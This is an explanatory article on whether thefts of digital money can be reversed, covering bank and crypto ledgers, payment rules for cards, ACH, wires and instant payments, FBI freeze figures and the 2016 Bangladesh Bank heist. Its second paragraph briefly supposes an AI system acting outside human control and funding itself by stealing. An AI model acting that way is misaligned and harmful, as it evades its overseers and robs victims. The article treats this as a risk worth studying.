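# Reversibility of Digitally Seized Money and Assets

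## What a thief of digital money controls

Most money today consists of entries in electronic ledgers, which record who holds what. A bank, a company or a network of computers may keep the ledger, and each payment changes its entries. An intruder who breaks into a bank's payment system, or copies the secret codes that guard a cryptocurrency, can sometimes change the entries in their own favour. Thieves do not always keep what they take, because a bank may cancel the payment, a court may order the money returned, a company may block it, or other people may refuse to accept it.

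How far and how quickly a theft of digital money can be undone matters to banks, police forces and governments that block one another's assets. It also matters for AI safety, because an AI system acting for its own ends, outside the control of any person or organisation, might try to fund itself by stealing. In each case, the question is whether someone or something that controls a financial network can keep the resources it gains after the victim notices.

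### Four kinds of digital holding

A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer. If a customer has £500 in a current account, the bank owes them £500, and the figure on the screen records that debt. The customer owns no particular banknotes in the vault. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, describe money as a type of IOU that is special only because everyone trusts that other people will accept it. Banks create and erase this money by editing their own ledgers. The Bank of England's *How is money created?* explains that when a bank lends £100, it credits the borrower's account with £100 that did not exist before, and the money disappears as the borrower repays. Such deposits make up 79% of the money in the UK economy, and notes and coins only 3%.

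The other 18% is reserves, the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank and use to pay one another. Reserves are also claims, with the central bank as the debtor.

A stablecoin is a digital token, usually issued by a company, that is meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, distinguishes two kinds of token in *Digital Assets* (2023), the summary of a final report. People value some tokens in themselves, while others embody a right that lets the holder demand performance of an obligation. A stablecoin that its issuer promises to redeem is the second kind. Its holder has a claim on the issuer, on terms the issuer has set, and the token keeps its intended value only while people believe the issuer will pay.

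Bitcoin and ether are native coins, meaning cryptocurrencies with no issuer, so nobody owes their holders anything. A holder has an entry in a ledger and a secret key for transferring it, and the entry is worth what someone else will pay for it.

A thief's control over stolen digital money depends heavily on whether someone owes the holder payment. A bank balance, a reserve balance or a stablecoin has an institution behind it that can check its records, decide that something has gone wrong and refuse to pay. A court can also give that institution orders. A native coin has no such institution behind it, so it is harder to take back, but no one has promised to give the thief anything for it.

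### Payment messages and the movement of money

Swift, the network that banks use for international payments, carries messages between banks but holds no funds and manages no customer accounts. It is a cooperative that connects more than 11,000 banks, securities firms and other institutions in over 200 countries and territories. When a company asks its bank to pay a supplier abroad, the bank sends the instruction in a Swift message. The money moves only at settlement, when banks change the balances they hold with one another or at a central bank. An intruder who forges a payment message has therefore made a request that appears to come from someone entitled to make it, but has not yet taken any money. The theft still needs a bank to act on the request, another bank to credit the receiving account, and usually a person to withdraw the money. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance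 to stop the theft, until the payment reaches finality, the point after which the system's rules no longer allow anyone to cancel it.

### Blockchains and private keys

A blockchain is a shared ledger, and many computers each keep a copy of it. They add new transfers in batches called blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the block before it. If someone altered an old entry, the later fingerprints would no longer match, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. Anyone can read the whole ledger of a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's. Its entries belong to addresses, which are strings of characters, and it contains no names.

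A private key is a very large secret number that matches an address. Software uses the key to sign a transfer digitally, and the network's computers can check the signature without learning the key. If the signature is valid and the coins at the address are unspent, they accept the transfer. They do not check who signed or how that person got the key. People keep their keys in a "wallet", which may be a program or a small device. The coins themselves are entries on the blockchain. A thief therefore needs only a copy of the key, and the owner may still have the device days after the coins are gone.

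### Control, title and use

Someone who has changed a ledger in their own favour may have control, title, use, or some combination of these. Control is the power to move the entry, and title is the legal right to it. Use is the ability to exchange the asset for something else, which depends on finding someone who will accept it.

Control is the digital equivalent of possession. The Law Commission deliberately leaves the term undefined, but describes it as the ability to exclude others from a thing or give them access, and to put the thing to its possible uses. A person can control a digital thing while someone else holds title to it. English law used to recognise only two kinds of personal property, physical objects and rights that a person can enforce by suing, such as a bank deposit. A bitcoin is neither, which left doubt about whether it could be property. The UK Parliament's *Property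 (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* removed that doubt by providing that a digital thing can be the object of property rights even though it fits neither category. An owner who loses the key therefore still legally owns the coin. Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View* quotes the Law Commission's conclusion that control, together with the intention to hold, can create a separate legal interest, which may rank below a superior title. By analogy with stolen goods, such an interest might help a thief against a second thief, but not against the owner.

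A robber who steals cash controls the notes but has no title to them. The lack of title hardly matters when the robber spends the notes, because a shopkeeper cannot tell a stolen £20 note from any other. Under English law, a shopkeeper who honestly accepts the note as payment can also keep it, so the victim loses the right to that note.

The law has not settled whether someone who innocently buys stolen tokens can keep them. The Law Commission favours letting the courts develop a defence for anyone who buys a token in good faith, for value and without notice of the theft. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model rules of private law, has adopted a similar rule. Dechert's *UNIDROIT adopts Principles On Digital Assets And Private Law* explains that an innocent recipient who has control of the asset takes it free of other people's property claims. Such rules protect the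 buyer without reducing the thief's liability, but they make stolen coins easier to sell. A victim who traces a coin across a public ledger to its current address may also find that the holder is an innocent buyer with a better claim. Publicity presumably helps the victim, since a buyer who has seen the address on a list of stolen funds will struggle to plead ignorance.

In March 2026 a UK Jurisdiction Taskforce panel of lawyers and technical experts under Lord Justice Zacaroli published non-binding guidance for judges on control of digital assets. According to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), the panel holds that knowing the password to a bank account is not genuine control, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger does not extinguish the debt. If an intruder deletes the record of a customer's £500, the bank still owes the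 customer £500. The holder of a private key, by contrast, can move the asset whatever a court has decided, much as someone holding a physical object can carry it off.

This seems right as law, but it somewhat understates what thieves can do. An intruder with the password can instruct the bank to pay, and if the bank obeys and an accomplice withdraws the cash from the receiving account, the intruder has had all the control the theft required. That control lasts only while both banks believe the instructions. The money that arrives in the accomplice's account is only a debt that the second bank owes, and that bank can refuse to pay it out.

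The same distinction applies to cryptocurrency. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) lists the ways of exercising control that the panel examined: directly, with a private key; through a smart contract, a program that moves assets automatically under fixed rules; or by delegation to an exchange or other custodian. When a customer leaves bitcoin with an exchange, the exchange holds the keys. Someone who steals the customer's password still has to go through the exchange to move the coins, while an intruder who gets the keys can move them without it. Some owners use wallets that need signatures from several keyholders, so one stolen key may be useless.

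### A stolen bitcoin key

An English High Court case shows that control of digital money can be separate from title to it and use of it. *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (Cotter, 2026) concerns 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million over the course of the proceedings. Nobody disputes that they belong to the claimant. He kept the key on an offline device protected by a six-digit PIN, but anyone with his "seed phrase", a list of 24 random words, could recreate the wallet on another device. On 2 August 2023 the coins left his address without his knowledge. He alleges that his estranged wife, alone or with her sister, secretly recorded him to get the phrase. She denies involvement, and her counsel suggested that the sister or a third party might have been responsible. Cotter rated the claimant's chances of success as very high, but did so on an interim application, without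 a trial.

After several transfers, the coins ended up at 71 publicly visible addresses, none of them at an exchange. In November 2025 another judge ordered the wife to disclose any PINs, recovery phrases and wallets that could give access to the coins, and she answered that she was unaware of any information she had to provide. The police had earlier searched her home and taken ten wallets and five recovery phrases. They could get into four of the wallets, and have since said that they will take no further action unless new evidence appears. Because no exchange holds the coins, the court has no company it can order to return them and can only put pressure on people.

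So far, the owner has only been able to sue on his title. Cotter struck out his claim in conversion, the usual English remedy against someone who wrongfully deals with another person's goods, because binding precedent limits it to tangible things. Other claims survive, including one to enforce his property right in the coins. The judge thought it would offend common understanding if an owner who proved these facts could recover neither the bitcoin nor its value.

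Whoever has the key does not seem to have gained much from it either. The claimant had put recording equipment in the house, and the transcripts, whose accuracy the wife disputes, include a discussion of how to turn so much bitcoin into money. The speakers worry that a bank would ask where it came from, that ten banks would not be enough to hold it, and that somebody might report them for money laundering. One says she does not know whether it can be cashed out. They also talk about using it in small amounts. When Cotter gave judgment in March 2026, the coins had not moved since 21 December 2023, which he found consistent with the difficulties in the recordings. But this is weak evidence that nobody could spend them. The police made their arrest two days after the last transfer, so the holder may be waiting, or may have lost the key when the police took the devices.

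A government can also control digital money without having settled title to it. The UK holds more than £5 billion in cryptocurrency that it seized in a fraud case. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that a London court ruled that Chinese law must determine whether the victims are owed a share of it.

### A frozen stablecoin, and how a holding can fail

A thief who takes stablecoins usually shares control of them with the issuer from the start. The issuer can add the thief's address to a list of blocked addresses in the program that runs the token. The network then rejects every transfer from that address, even though the thief still has the key and the signatures are valid. Until then, the thief has full use of the tokens. The freeze does not settle who owns them.

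A thief can lose the use or value of stolen digital money in four ways. First, someone may reverse the transfer and return the value to the payer, which is a real risk wherever a bank or company keeps the ledger. Second, someone may freeze the money, leaving the thief with a balance they can't control. Third, sellers may refuse it. Even a coin that the thief can move freely is useless to them if every exchange and bank turns them away, and a public ledger lets all of those businesses watch the same addresses. Some newer systems hide transaction details or the controller's identity, which, as Mayer Brown notes, limits what anyone can prove without the controller's cooperation. Fourth, the asset may become worthless because the bank or issuer behind it collapses or because buyers lose faith in the coin. A large enough theft could itself cause this, particularly on a small network.

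A victim can be fully compensated without the thief losing anything. If a bank refunds a customer out of its own funds, the thief may still have all the stolen money. Figures for money "recovered" may therefore include refunds that took nothing from the thief.

Timing matters as much as the type of failure. A freeze on Friday does not undo a purchase the thief made on Thursday. If the thief bought something that gets used up, such as a week of computer rental, there may be nothing left to recover.

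## When a bank payment becomes final and how it can be undone

A bank payment cannot be cancelled once it is final. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer. Under these standards, clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, should complete that transfer by the end of the agreed day.

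Banks want payments to become final quickly and at a definite moment because they pass money on soon after receiving it. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B £50 million at 10 a.m., Bank B uses the money to pay Bank C at 11, and Bank A collapses at noon. If the officials winding up Bank A could cancel its payment to Bank B, Bank B would be £50 million short and might fail as well.

Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998), known as the Settlement Finality Directive, bars banks and outsiders from revoking a payment order after a moment that each payment system sets in its rules. Under Article 3, an order that entered the system before insolvency proceedings opened remains binding. An order that entered later but on the same business day is binding only if the system's operator can prove that it neither knew nor had reason to know of the insolvency. The European Parliament's *Banks*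 (1998), a summary of the law, gives the directive's purpose as reducing systemic risk, the risk that one institution's failure spreads to others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the directive with a regulation, which would apply in every member state without separate national laws.

These rules also apply to dishonest payments, so a bank that sends money on a thief's instructions cannot revoke the order once the payment is final. But finality does not give the thief a right to keep the money, or prevent the receiving bank from sending the same amount back. Undoing a final payment therefore means making a second payment in the opposite direction. Somebody must still have the money and either agree to return it or have a duty to. How often that happens depends a good deal on the kind of payment.

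### Card payments

Card payments are the easiest for a payer to undo. When someone buys a laptop online, the cardholder's bank pays the shop's bank, which pays the shop. If the cardholder then reports that somebody else used the card, their bank can credit their account and reverse the charge through the card network, which is called a chargeback. The shop's bank takes the money from the shop, which can contest the claim with evidence that the real cardholder made the purchase. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days for fraud disputes, and US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50.

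When a thief uses a stolen card online, the shop usually bears the loss. The cardholder's bank usually bears it if the buyer passed an extra check, such as entering a code from that bank, and tends to bear it when a thief uses a stolen chip card in person. Reversing the payment does not recover goods the thief has already collected. A thief who charges stolen cards through a fake shop is more likely to lose the proceeds, because the shop's bank can hold them back. If the thief has already withdrawn the money, that bank has to cover the chargebacks.

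### Direct debits and batch transfers

Banks in the United States process wages, bills and many other routine payments in batches through a network called the Automated Clearing House, or ACH. The payer can send the money, which is called an ACH credit, or the recipient can pull it from the payer's account, which is called an ACH debit.

Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, gives banks short deadlines for most returns. According to its *Return Efficiencies* (2026), a set of proposed amendments that also reproduces existing rules, a returned payment must generally reach the other bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. If a consumer signs a statement that a debit was unauthorised, their bank has much longer and can return it until the banking day after the sixtieth calendar day. The bank must promptly put the money back in the consumer's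 account.

Companies don't get the 60 days for most debits. If a thief pulls money from a company's account on Monday, the return must reach the bank that originated the debit by the time that bank opens on Wednesday, so the company has little more than a day to notice. A later return needs that bank's agreement. From September 2028, the proposed amendments would shorten the deadline for some returns to the next banking day.

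The bank that sent a returned debit into the network has to give the money back, and will then try to recover it from the customer who collected it. If that customer is a thief who has emptied the account, the bank bears the loss. It can still be liable after the return deadline, because it has guaranteed that the account holder authorised the debit. Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims* allows the consumer's bank to claim on that guarantee for debits from the previous two years, and for some older ones. Banks therefore have good reason to be careful about which customers they let collect debits.

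An intruder who has taken over someone's account can instead push money out, and these payments, called credits, are harder to get back. A sender can reverse an ACH payment within five banking days, but only to correct certain errors. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists duplicates, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount and some wrong dates, along with certain payments to departing employees. The limits protect recipients. For example, an employer that failed to fund its payroll may not reverse its staff's wages. The recipient's bank can return an improper reversal.

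To recover a stolen credit, the sending bank has to ask the receiving bank to return it. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* explains that since October 2024 the sending bank can ask for any reason, as long as it promises to cover the receiving bank's losses from complying. The receiving bank may refuse, but since April 2025 it must reply within ten banking days. If the receiving bank suspects fraud, it can also act without a request, either by returning the payment within the ordinary two-day limit or by delaying its customer's access to the money while it contacts the sending bank.

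### Wires

A wire is a payment that a bank sends immediately instead of in a batch, and businesses use wires for large sums. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most wires. It treats each bank's instruction to the next as a separate payment order. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) contains New York's version of the rules for cancelling a payment order.

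A sender can cancel a payment order if the notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. The victim's bank accepts by carrying out the order, and the recipient's bank generally accepts when it receives the money or pays its customer, so on a fast system the sender may have only minutes to cancel. After acceptance, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a payment-system rule makes its agreement unnecessary. If the bank that agrees has already sent an order to the next bank, it must cancel that order too.

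Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment order, the bank's consent alone is not enough to cancel it. The order must also have been unauthorised, or have resulted from a mistake that led to a duplicate payment, an overpayment or a payment to someone who was not entitled to it. A payment system cannot add to these grounds through its own rules. If the cancellation succeeds, the recipient's bank may recover from its customer what it paid out, as far as the law on mistaken payments allows.

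Some of the other conditions disadvantage victims of theft. If the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must also pass it unless the bank waives the requirement, so an intruder who has changed the victim's password may have made the payment harder to stop. If the bank agrees to cancel a payment order it has already accepted, the sender must normally pay the bank's costs, including lawyers' fees, even if the cancellation fails. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls the rules "quite bank-friendly" and discusses a Pennsylvania decision about a law firm that a hacker had tricked into wiring $580,000 for a nonexistent client.

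Other parts of Article 4A determine who bears the loss if nobody recovers the money. The bank must normally refund a wire that its customer did not authorise. But the customer usually bears the loss if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. Customers who were tricked into sending a wire themselves did authorise it, so they usually bear the loss too.

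### Instant payments

Instant payment systems, such as Faster Payments in the UK and FedNow in the United States, deliver money within seconds at any hour. The payer has no right to cancel a payment after it settles. Their bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank may be unable or unwilling to return it.

The speed of instant payments helps thieves. A fraudulent wire ordered on a Friday evening will usually wait until the next business day, which gives the victim a weekend to spot it, but an instant payment arrives immediately, when the bank's fraud staff may be off duty. The recipient can also forward the money by the same method, so it may pass through several banks before the victim checks their account. Because so little can be done afterwards, regulators have put more effort into checks before payment. Since October 2025, for example, banks in the euro area have had to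 tell customers whether the name they typed matches the account they are about to pay.

US federal law requires banks to refund most or all of an unauthorised electronic transfer from a consumer's account if the consumer reports it in time. This covers instant payments made by an intruder, but generally not payments the consumer was tricked into making.

### How a recall works

When the payer has no right to cancel, the usual remedy is a recall, in which the payer's bank asks the receiving bank to send the money back. After the victim reports the theft, the victim's bank identifies the payment and contacts the receiving bank, which checks how much of the money is left in the account and decides whether to block it. The receiving bank may then return the money, or hold it while its customer objects or a court decides who should have it.

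A recall depends on the money still being in the receiving account. While a stolen $10,000 is there, the receiving bank can block withdrawals and send the money back at no cost to itself. If the customer has withdrawn $8,000, only $2,000 remains, and the bank generally has no duty to cover the rest from its own funds, even when it accepts that the payment was fraudulent. If the money has moved to another bank, the victim or their bank has to find that bank and ask again.

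The receiving bank also takes a risk by helping. It can't easily tell a request that reports a theft from one made by a buyer who regrets a purchase, and if it returns the money wrongly, its own customer can demand it back. Banks therefore ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover any loss that results from complying. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to ask their bank for one at the same time as the recall. Drafting and approving the indemnity takes time, though, and a thief can empty an account well within the ten banking days that Nacha allows for a reply. Time zones and public holidays can also delay international recalls, and the stop request that Bangladesh Bank sent to Manila in 2016 failed.

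### What the FBI manages to freeze

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to speed up this process. Victims file a complaint with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a case where having this contact helped. Home buyers had sent more than $449,000 to an impostor posing as their lawyers, and their real lawyers tried several times to reach the receiving bank without success. When the team made its request, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

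The team also follows money to a second bank if it has the details, and works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police on payments abroad. Its results for three years appear below. The 2023 figures come from the FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2023* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from a summary by Anvilogic, a security company.

| Year | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
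|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,008 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% |
| 2024 | over 3,000 | $848 million | $561 million | 66% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The team froze more money each year, but between 2024 and 2025 the amount frozen rose by about a fifth while the attempted thefts it dealt with rose by more than a third. A change in the kind of fraud may be one reason. Most of the team's cases used to involve business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or manager to get a company to send money to the wrong account. In 2025 the FBI saw more cases in which intruders had taken over accounts, and these can involve 50 or more simultaneous ACH payments to accounts at several banks. Freezing many accounts presumably takes longer than freezing one, although the FBI does not attribute the lower rate to this.

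Payments within the United States were easier to stop than payments abroad. The FBI reports that the team froze 61% of the $833 million lost in domestic cases. Subtracting the domestic figures from the totals implies that the team froze roughly 52% of the about $331 million lost in international cases.

These rates are a poor guide to what happens in a typical online theft. Victims reported almost $20.9 billion in losses to the complaint center in 2025, and the cases in which the team sought a freeze made up less than 6% of that. Many of the other losses involved cryptocurrency or money that had probably moved too far to pursue through banks. In its domestic summary, the bureau also calls the share of money frozen the "recovery rate", but a freeze only stops the money from moving. The victim may get it back weeks or months later, or may have to share it with other victims of the same account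 holder.

A freeze can still protect people who have not yet lost anything. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The account holder was the victim of a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because the receiving bank already knew about the account, it contacted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

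### Reversal and reimbursement

A reversal returns money from the account that received it, while in a reimbursement a bank or someone else pays the victim. The two are easy to confuse because the victim's bank statement may look the same in both cases.

A victim's right to reimbursement often depends on who gave the payment instruction. Nacha distinguishes unauthorised payments from payments made under "false pretenses". An intruder makes the first kind from someone else's account, while the account holder makes the second because someone lied about who they are or whose account will receive the money. A payment to a fraudster posing as the tax office is of the second kind. A payment for shoddy goods is neither, and Nacha leaves the buyer and seller to settle it.

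UK law has long required banks to refund most unauthorised payments, normally by the end of the next business day. Customers who were tricked into sending money themselves had much weaker protection until 7 October 2024, although many banks paid some claims voluntarily. Since then, banks have had to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and small charities who lose money this way through Faster Payments. The limit was initially £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank usually has to pay within five business days and can then collect half from the bank that received the money. It may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim from a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. A parallel scheme covers CHAPS, the UK's system for large payments, but neither scheme covers payments abroad.

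Suppose a pensioner in Leeds sends £20,000 to someone posing as her bank, and an accomplice withdraws it in cash. She will probably get nearly all of it back within about a week, with her bank and the receiving bank each paying about £10,000, but the thief will still have the £20,000. If the receiving bank had frozen the account before the withdrawal, she would have recovered roughly the same amount and the thief would have got nothing. The reimbursement rules may make such freezes more likely, because the receiving bank now pays half the reimbursement. The rules could also make customers less careful, which is the usual argument for the deduction from reimbursements and the exception for gross negligence.

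### The same theft by card, wire and instant payment

Suppose a thief steals $10,000 from an American consumer without her knowledge. The thief either buys goods online with her credit card, or gets into her bank account and sends the money to an accomplice by wire or instant payment. She reports the theft as soon as she notices it. The chances of recovery below are judgements based on the rules above, not measured rates.

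| Method | Noticed after one hour | Noticed after ten days | Who usually bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The shop may still be able to cancel delivery | A chargeback is still available, but the thief probably has the goods | The shop |
| Wire | A quick recall may catch most of the money | Her bank can still ask, but the account is probably empty | Her bank, or the consumer if it followed the agreed security procedure |
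| Instant payment | A recall may work if the accomplice has been slow | Recovery is unlikely unless a bank has already frozen the account | Her bank |

If the thief used the consumer's card, the delay matters little to her, because after ten days she is still well within the dispute period and should lose no more than $50. But the shop may lose $10,000 worth of goods on an order it could have cancelled without the delay.

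Both banks may accept a wire order within an hour, so the victim will probably need their cooperation to cancel it even if she acts quickly. An unaccepted order lapses automatically at the end of the fifth business day after its execution or payment date, but a thief's wire is unlikely to remain unaccepted for that long.

The instant payment may be the hardest of the three to recover, but she could still end up better off than with the wire, because her bank generally has to refund an unauthorised transfer that she reports promptly. If the thief had instead persuaded her to send the $10,000 herself, she would probably bear the loss in the United States, but a UK consumer who made a similar domestic payment would usually get nearly all of it back. In both countries, the accomplice could have withdrawn the money within the first hour.

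## The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016

Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, has kept its foreign reserves since 1972 in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), part of the US central bank. In February 2016, intruders used Bangladesh Bank's own Swift login to order almost $1 billion out of that account. Most of the orders failed, but $101 million left New York. A request to stop $81 million of it failed in Manila. About $66 million of the $101 million is still missing more than ten years later.

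Much of what the public knows about the money's route comes from a lawsuit Bangladesh Bank brought against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the $81 million. The New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022) sets out the central bank's allegations by day and account. Judge Andrea Masley assumed in that ruling that the allegations were true, as judges generally do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before trial. RCBC denies that it was part of any conspiracy.

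### Thirty-five forged instructions

The intruders began in January 2015 by emailing Bangladesh Bank employees links to malicious software. A year later they could log in to the bank's Swift system. On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, after the bank had closed, they sent 36 payment orders to the New York Fed, where it was morning.

The New York Fed rejected 35 of the orders because they lacked routing details. A foreign bank usually receives dollars through its account at an American bank, called a correspondent bank, and the thieves had not named one. When the New York Fed messaged Bangladesh Bank about the faults, the intruders corrected 34 of the orders and sent them again. The New York Fed then carried out four, totaling $81,001,662.12. It paid the money into RCBC's accounts at Wells Fargo, Citibank and Bank of New York Mellon, which passed it on to Manila.

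This probably explains why some sources count 36 orders and others 35. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) counts 35 orders for $951 million, which matches the 34 corrected orders plus the one that went through on the first attempt. The New York Fed never paid the other 30, worth about $850 million.

The first order to go through sent $20 million to Pan Asia Banking Corporation in Sri Lanka. That bank flagged the payment as suspicious and returned the money. *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026), from Bangladesh's state news agency BSS, attributes the transfer's failure to the hackers' misspelling of "foundation" in the recipient's name.

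### Five days in Manila

The thieves had prepared the Manila accounts in May 2015, when RCBC's Jupiter Street branch opened five US dollar accounts under invented names, each with a $500 deposit and a fake driving licence. Nobody used them until the stolen money reached four of them on 5 February 2016.

The timing also helped the thieves, because Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines for the Lunar New Year. The account below mostly follows Bangladesh Bank's allegations, with some details from the court's later ruling, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023).

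| Day | Closed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | – | The intruders send their orders after hours in Dhaka |
| Friday 5 February | Dhaka | $81 million reaches the four accounts and $22.7 million leaves them. RCBC blocks the accounts in the evening, but a senior manager has the block lifted after 45 minutes |
| Sunday 7 February | Manila | Someone logs RCBC out of its Swift server at 6:54 a.m. |
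| Monday 8 February | Manila | Bangladesh Bank sends three messages asking RCBC to stop or freeze the payments |
| Tuesday 9 February | – | RCBC logs back in at 9:11 a.m. About $58.2 million leaves the four accounts by 11:37. RCBC blocks them at 3:31 p.m. |

Bangladesh Bank alleges that $58 million was still in the four RCBC accounts on Tuesday morning, that RCBC's head office forwarded the stop request to the branch, and that branch staff emptied the accounts within the hour. This is worse for RCBC than the impression news reports often give, that the money had already gone when RCBC read the request. By the time RCBC blocked the accounts, they held $68,335.63. PCIJ adds that the Philippine government's Anti-Money Laundering Council had alerted RCBC's top officials at about 5 p.m. on Monday, so they may have known about the theft before the branch opened.

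Much of the $58.2 million stayed at RCBC that morning. According to PCIJ, the branch recorded over-the-counter withdrawals and then deposited $42.9 million in another RCBC account, which it had opened on the Friday in the name of a trading business called Centurytex. The man named as the account's owner says someone forged his signature. The money then went to currency dealers' accounts, some of them also at RCBC. On Wednesday, a day after RCBC had read the first stop request, one dealer was still able to change $15 million into pesos there. Bangladesh Bank had asked RCBC to freeze particular accounts, and the request did not cover the accounts the money had moved to.

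### How the trail ended in the casinos

The main dealer was Philrem, a licensed company whose ordinary business was sending home the wages of Filipinos working abroad. About $80.9 million passed through its accounts. Philrem changed most of it into pesos and distributed it to three destinations between 5 and 13 February:

- About $29 million went to the company that runs the Solaire casino.
- About $21 million went to Eastern Hawaii Leisure, which runs the Midas casino and belongs to a businessman named Kam Sin Wong.
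- Weikang Xu, who organised gambling trips, received $18 million and 600 million pesos in cash, although the lawsuit alleges that some of this probably went to Wong. At the exchange rate of about 47 pesos to the dollar, the total was a little over $30 million.

These amounts add up to almost everything that reached Manila, so investigators could trace the stolen money as far as the casinos but had much more trouble tracing it after that.

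Solaire used the pesos to issue chips to 20 people, including Xu. The gamblers exchanged about three-quarters of these chips for the private chips of "junkets", businesses that bring wealthy players to a casino and often run separate rooms for them. They then played until 10 March. Bangladesh Bank alleges that they could exchange their chips for cash at the end of each night.

Unlike a bank transfer, a casino chip carries no record of who paid and who received it. When a gambler bets stolen money and loses, it goes to the casino or the junket. If the gambler wins, the payout comes from money that may have nothing to do with the theft. After a month of betting, nobody can show that a particular bundle of notes came from New York. Philippine law at the time also exempted casinos from reporting suspicious transactions, so investigators had fewer records to find.

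The casinos had little left to hand over. Solaire stopped the games more than a week after Philippine newspapers reported where the money was, and confiscated chips and cash worth about 109 million pesos ($2.3 million), 8% of what it had received. At the Midas, 550 million pesos was exchanged for chips at a junket that Wong ran, and by 2 March only 40 million pesos' worth remained.

Even when prosecutors had identified the recipient, they struggled to show that he knew the money was stolen. Wong told the Philippine Senate that he had received it as repayment of a client's gambling debt. The Philippine Department of Justice accepted that a substantial part of the money had ended up with Wong and Xu, but dropped the charges against both for lack of evidence about what they knew.

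### What came back

| | Orders | Amount | Share of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 35 | $951 million | 100% |
| Blocked in New York | 30 | about $850 million | 89% |
| Returned from Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million | 2% |
| Reached Manila | 4 | $81 million | 9% |
| Recovered from the Philippines | – | about $15 million | 1.5% |
| Still missing | – | about $66 million | 7% |

Almost all the money recovered from the Philippines came from Wong, who handed over $4.6 million and 450 million pesos, together worth about $14 million. RCBC returned only about $68,000, roughly what was left in the blocked accounts. The stop request therefore saved less than 0.1 per cent of the money that reached Manila.

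*Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, from the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, gives the same breakdown of $68,000 recovered through RCBC and approximately $14 million by other means. Most sources round the total to $15 million. A Bengali-language report from bdnews24.com (2026) also gives $15 million but puts the missing amount at $66.4 million, which implies a recovery of about $14.6 million.

The Star's *Philippine bank says it preserves ties with big US banks* (2016) gives a higher figure of $18 million. This most likely includes money that people had found or promised as well as what Wong surrendered. The $15 million, Solaire's $2.3 million and the roughly $209,000 in earnings that Philrem promised to give back add up to about $17.5 million. There is no sign that the extra amounts reached Bangladesh, so $15 million is the better figure for what the country got back.

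### The Dhaka order of September 2025

On 18 September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC under Bangladesh's money-laundering law, and the Criminal Investigation Department (CID) of the Bangladesh police sent a copy of the order to RCBC's senior officials. Banglanews24.com's *$81m seized from RCBC in Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* (2025) wrongly reported that the authorities had confiscated the money in the Philippines. According to bdnews24.com's *Reserve theft* (2025), the head of the CID, Mohammad Sibgat Ullah, clarified at a press briefing that nobody had yet seized the funds.

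The stolen $81 million left RCBC in 2016, so reports that describe it as still held there are misleading. The Dhaka court's confiscation order is based on the CID's conclusion that RCBC itself committed money laundering, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). In effect, the order requires RCBC to reimburse Bangladesh from its own funds. It covers the full $81 million, although Bangladesh has already recovered about $15 million of that.

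A Bangladeshi court can't make a bank in Manila pay without help from the Philippine authorities. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reports that Ullah said he hoped RCBC would return the money to protect its reputation, but could not say whether the bank had acknowledged the order or how long recovery would take.

In its defence in the older New York dispute, RCBC described its handling of the fictitious accounts as a lapse in protocols and said it had no relationship with the alleged conspirators or control over them. In 2017 it accused Bangladesh Bank of a cover-up for refusing to release its internal investigation, and it later sued the bank for defamation in the Philippines.

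### The New York lawsuit and the criminal cases

Bangladesh Bank first sued in a US federal court in January 2019. That court dismissed the racketeering claim in March 2020 and declined to hear the other claims, so the central bank sued again two months later in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name.

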